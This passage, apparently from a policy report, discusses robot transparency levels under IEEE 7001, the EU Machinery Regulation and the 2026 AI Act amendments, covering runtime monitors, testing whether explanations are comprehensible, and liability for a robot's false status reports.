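| 1 | Written information about how the robot behaves | The manual explains that the robot drops points when its battery can't cover the route |
| 2 | Interactive training material | In a simulator, the operator lowers the charge and sees which points the robot drops |
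| 3 | An answer to "why did you do that?" | "I skipped point 4 because the full route needed 40 Wh and I had 35 Wh." |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | "If strong wind raised the cost to 9 Wh per point, I would inspect only two points." |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | The robot warns the operator as its margin shrinks, and gives a maintenance engineer the battery readings as well |

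A manufacturer can reach the first two levels without changing the robot. For level 3, the robot needs a record of its reasons, such as the trace behind the "Why did you do that?" button (Dennis, who helped develop the button, also co-wrote the paper on the draft). For level 4, it has to work out what it would do in a situation that hasn't happened, as in the "dry run" that Luckcuck and colleagues propose. For level 5, it has to judge what a person needs to know at each moment, which is hard to get right, as the unhelpful alerts in Jiang and colleagues' experiment showed.

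A robot could reach level 4 and still fall short of the Machinery Regulation if it explained its past actions and answered hypothetical questions perfectly but said what it was about to do only when asked.

Certifiers and investigators need other information. Winfield and colleagues expect certifiers to receive, at the lowest level, documents that show how the manufacturer verified and validated the system, including a technical specification. Higher levels may require the source code and everything needed to repeat the tests. For a learning system, certifiers would also need to know the source and contents of the training data. Investigators need a record of the events before and during an accident and, ideally, of the robot's internal decisions. Winfield and colleagues consider a recorder like an aircraft's black box essential.

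A robot can inform one group well and another badly. The certificate in MIT's car controller gives a certifier something precise to check, but a passenger learns very little from it. The Husky's red base helps an operator, but an investigator would also need to know which readings and rules led to the diagnosis.

IEEE 7009, a related standard, deals with what a system does after a failure. It covers methods for building fail-safe mechanisms and for measuring how safely a system fails. A robot could meet one standard and do poorly on the other. For example, the Husky could explain perfectly why it stopped, but still have stopped in a narrow passage where it blocked the way for its rescuers.

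### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed duties for high-risk AI systems. Article 13 requires providers to tell deployers, the organisations that use a system, about its capabilities, limits and accuracy, and to make its output interpretable to them. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee, override and stop it, and so that it helps them notice when they are relying on it too much. Under Article 26, deployers must assign this oversight to competent people.

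These articles do not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a part of the AI Act that lists products to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply. The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

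| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including the duty to communicate planned actions |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as some biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products it still covers directly, and, at the latest, the new AI requirements for machinery |

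The new machinery requirements must reflect Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, but Article 26 is not included. Manufacturers will therefore have to make robots that people can oversee, but the amendment does not call for a matching duty on the companies that use them. EU countries could fill this gap with their own rules to protect workers who use machines, which the Machinery Regulation allows.

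The requirements may also not cover the part of a robot that writes its reports. In the Digital Omnibus, the EU says that AI intended solely for user assistance does not perform a safety function. A language model that only turns log entries into English might fit that description. But a component can also count as a safety component if its failure endangers people, and a false message that an arm has stopped could put someone in danger.

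DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology industry's association, welcomes the end of double conformity assessment and claims that the change saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* also concludes that, in principle, machine makers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the move concerning and stresses that people must be able to trace failures and oversee the AI effectively.

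The two sides may disagree less about content than they seem to, because the new requirements must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The critics have a stronger case on timing, because the Commission's requirements may not apply until August 2028. Until they do, manufacturers can sell robots under the short passage on ergonomics and the record-keeping duties, without the more detailed rules on oversight.

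### Whether the robot's own check counts

The Machinery Regulation defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating that a product meets the essential requirements. Manufacturers carry out the assessment, and the European Parliament lists six higher-risk categories for which they must involve an independent third party. One category is safety components that use machine learning, have self-evolving behaviour and perform a safety function. A robot's own conclusion that it is still within its limits does not replace this assessment.

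The law instead treats a runtime monitor as needing assessment. Software counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function and is sold separately. A short monitor with fixed rules would not fall into the machine-learning category, but a failure detector that continues to learn might. Manufacturers therefore have both practical and technical reasons to avoid machine learning in the monitor.

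A monitor's records can still serve as evidence. Suppose a robot must keep a reserve of 5 Wh so that it never stops where it could injure someone. A log showing that the monitor checked the reserve before every trip could help the manufacturer answer an authority's request. The authority would then have to judge whether the check was the right one. In aviation, the ASTM standard for run-time assurance gives such checks a larger role, but engineers must still assure the monitor beforehand.

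The regulation also has no close equivalent to a robot leaving its certified bounds. The nearest is a "substantial modification", a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Self-certification is meant to detect changes such as a worn joint or unusually muddy water, which don't fit this definition well.

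### How to test "comprehensible"

The Machinery Regulation gives no test for whether an explanation is comprehensible. Certifico, a private compliance site, lists existing standards for the regulation's ergonomics requirements, but these cover risk assessment, physical effort and general ergonomic design. Until new harmonised standards appear, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and consider the state of science and technology, in order to avoid liability.

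*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents TOROS, a questionnaire in English, German and Italian that measures how explainable, legible and predictable people find a robot. It measures only perceived transparency, and people can find a wrong explanation clear. If the Husky reported a motor driver fault when a wheel was stuck, its message might still score well.

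A better test would also ask operators what the robot will do next and what they should do about it, much as Das and colleagues asked people to identify failures and choose solutions. Suppose that a standard required at least 90% of operators to answer correctly. If the true share were exactly 90%, the chance that 29 randomly chosen operators would all be right is:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

If 29 out of 29 people answered correctly, that would be reasonable evidence that the robot met the requirement for that message. A perfect result from 10 people would be weaker evidence, because it would occur 35% of the time even if one operator in ten misunderstood.

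The test would also need participants who resemble the robot's likely users. The regulation requires manufacturers to adapt the interface to foreseeable operators, and its recitals say that consumers know less about machines than professionals do. A message such as "Motor driver over temperature limit" may make sense to workers on an offshore platform but not to someone using a robot at home.

### Who answers for a wrong report

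Suppose a robot reports that it has stopped, but its brakes have failed, and an engineer walks up to it. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to design the robot so that control-system faults and reasonably foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations. In Conlon and colleagues' experiment, people tended to follow even random reports, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that the engineer's belief in the message was unforeseeable.

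A wrong report may cause expense without putting anyone in danger. For example, an engineer may lose a day taking a new motor driver offshore to a robot that actually has a stuck wheel. The regulation's safety requirements don't settle who pays for the trip, or how to divide the blame for the false report among the software developer, the robot's manufacturer and the company that used it.

The draft of IEEE 7001 requires information to be honest, which Winfield and colleagues interpret as neither false nor deceptive. Under a literal reading, a robot that gives false information by mistake would breach the standard. But to award a level, an assessor checks whether the robot demonstrably has the required property, such as the ability to answer "why did you do that?". A few correct answers during the assessment can't show that the robot's answers will be correct when a sensor fails a year later.

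### Approval that continues during use

The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to assess, before sale, the hazards it can foresee from the way a machine is intended to evolve. Fisher and colleagues doubt that a list of these hazards can be complete. If they are right, a robot could behave only in ways its manufacturer had assessed and still meet a danger that nobody had considered.

Bakirtzis and colleagues want certification to begin earlier and continue longer. They object that regulators tend to take a system's design as given and decide only where it may operate. In their drone example, engineers could instead change the design so that the drone lands on a rooftop, away from the delivery robot, if it loses its connection. A system could also return from monitored deployment to closer testing if the evidence required it.

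The final stage of their scheme would look for cases in which the system works correctly but its definition of success differs from its users'. The battery robot, for example, could pass all its own checks while repeatedly skipping the weld that worries its operator. A runtime monitor would detect no violation, so someone would have to ask the operator to find the mismatch.

The EU's rules will move some way in this direction once the machinery requirements reflect the AI Act's articles on monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The Digital Omnibus also requires the Commission to publish guidance on the AI Act's monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Manufacturers could use robots' own reports in that monitoring. But if a robot reported that it had left the conditions assumed in its risk assessment, its manufacturer or an authority would still have to decide whether other robots of the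 same model could stay in service.
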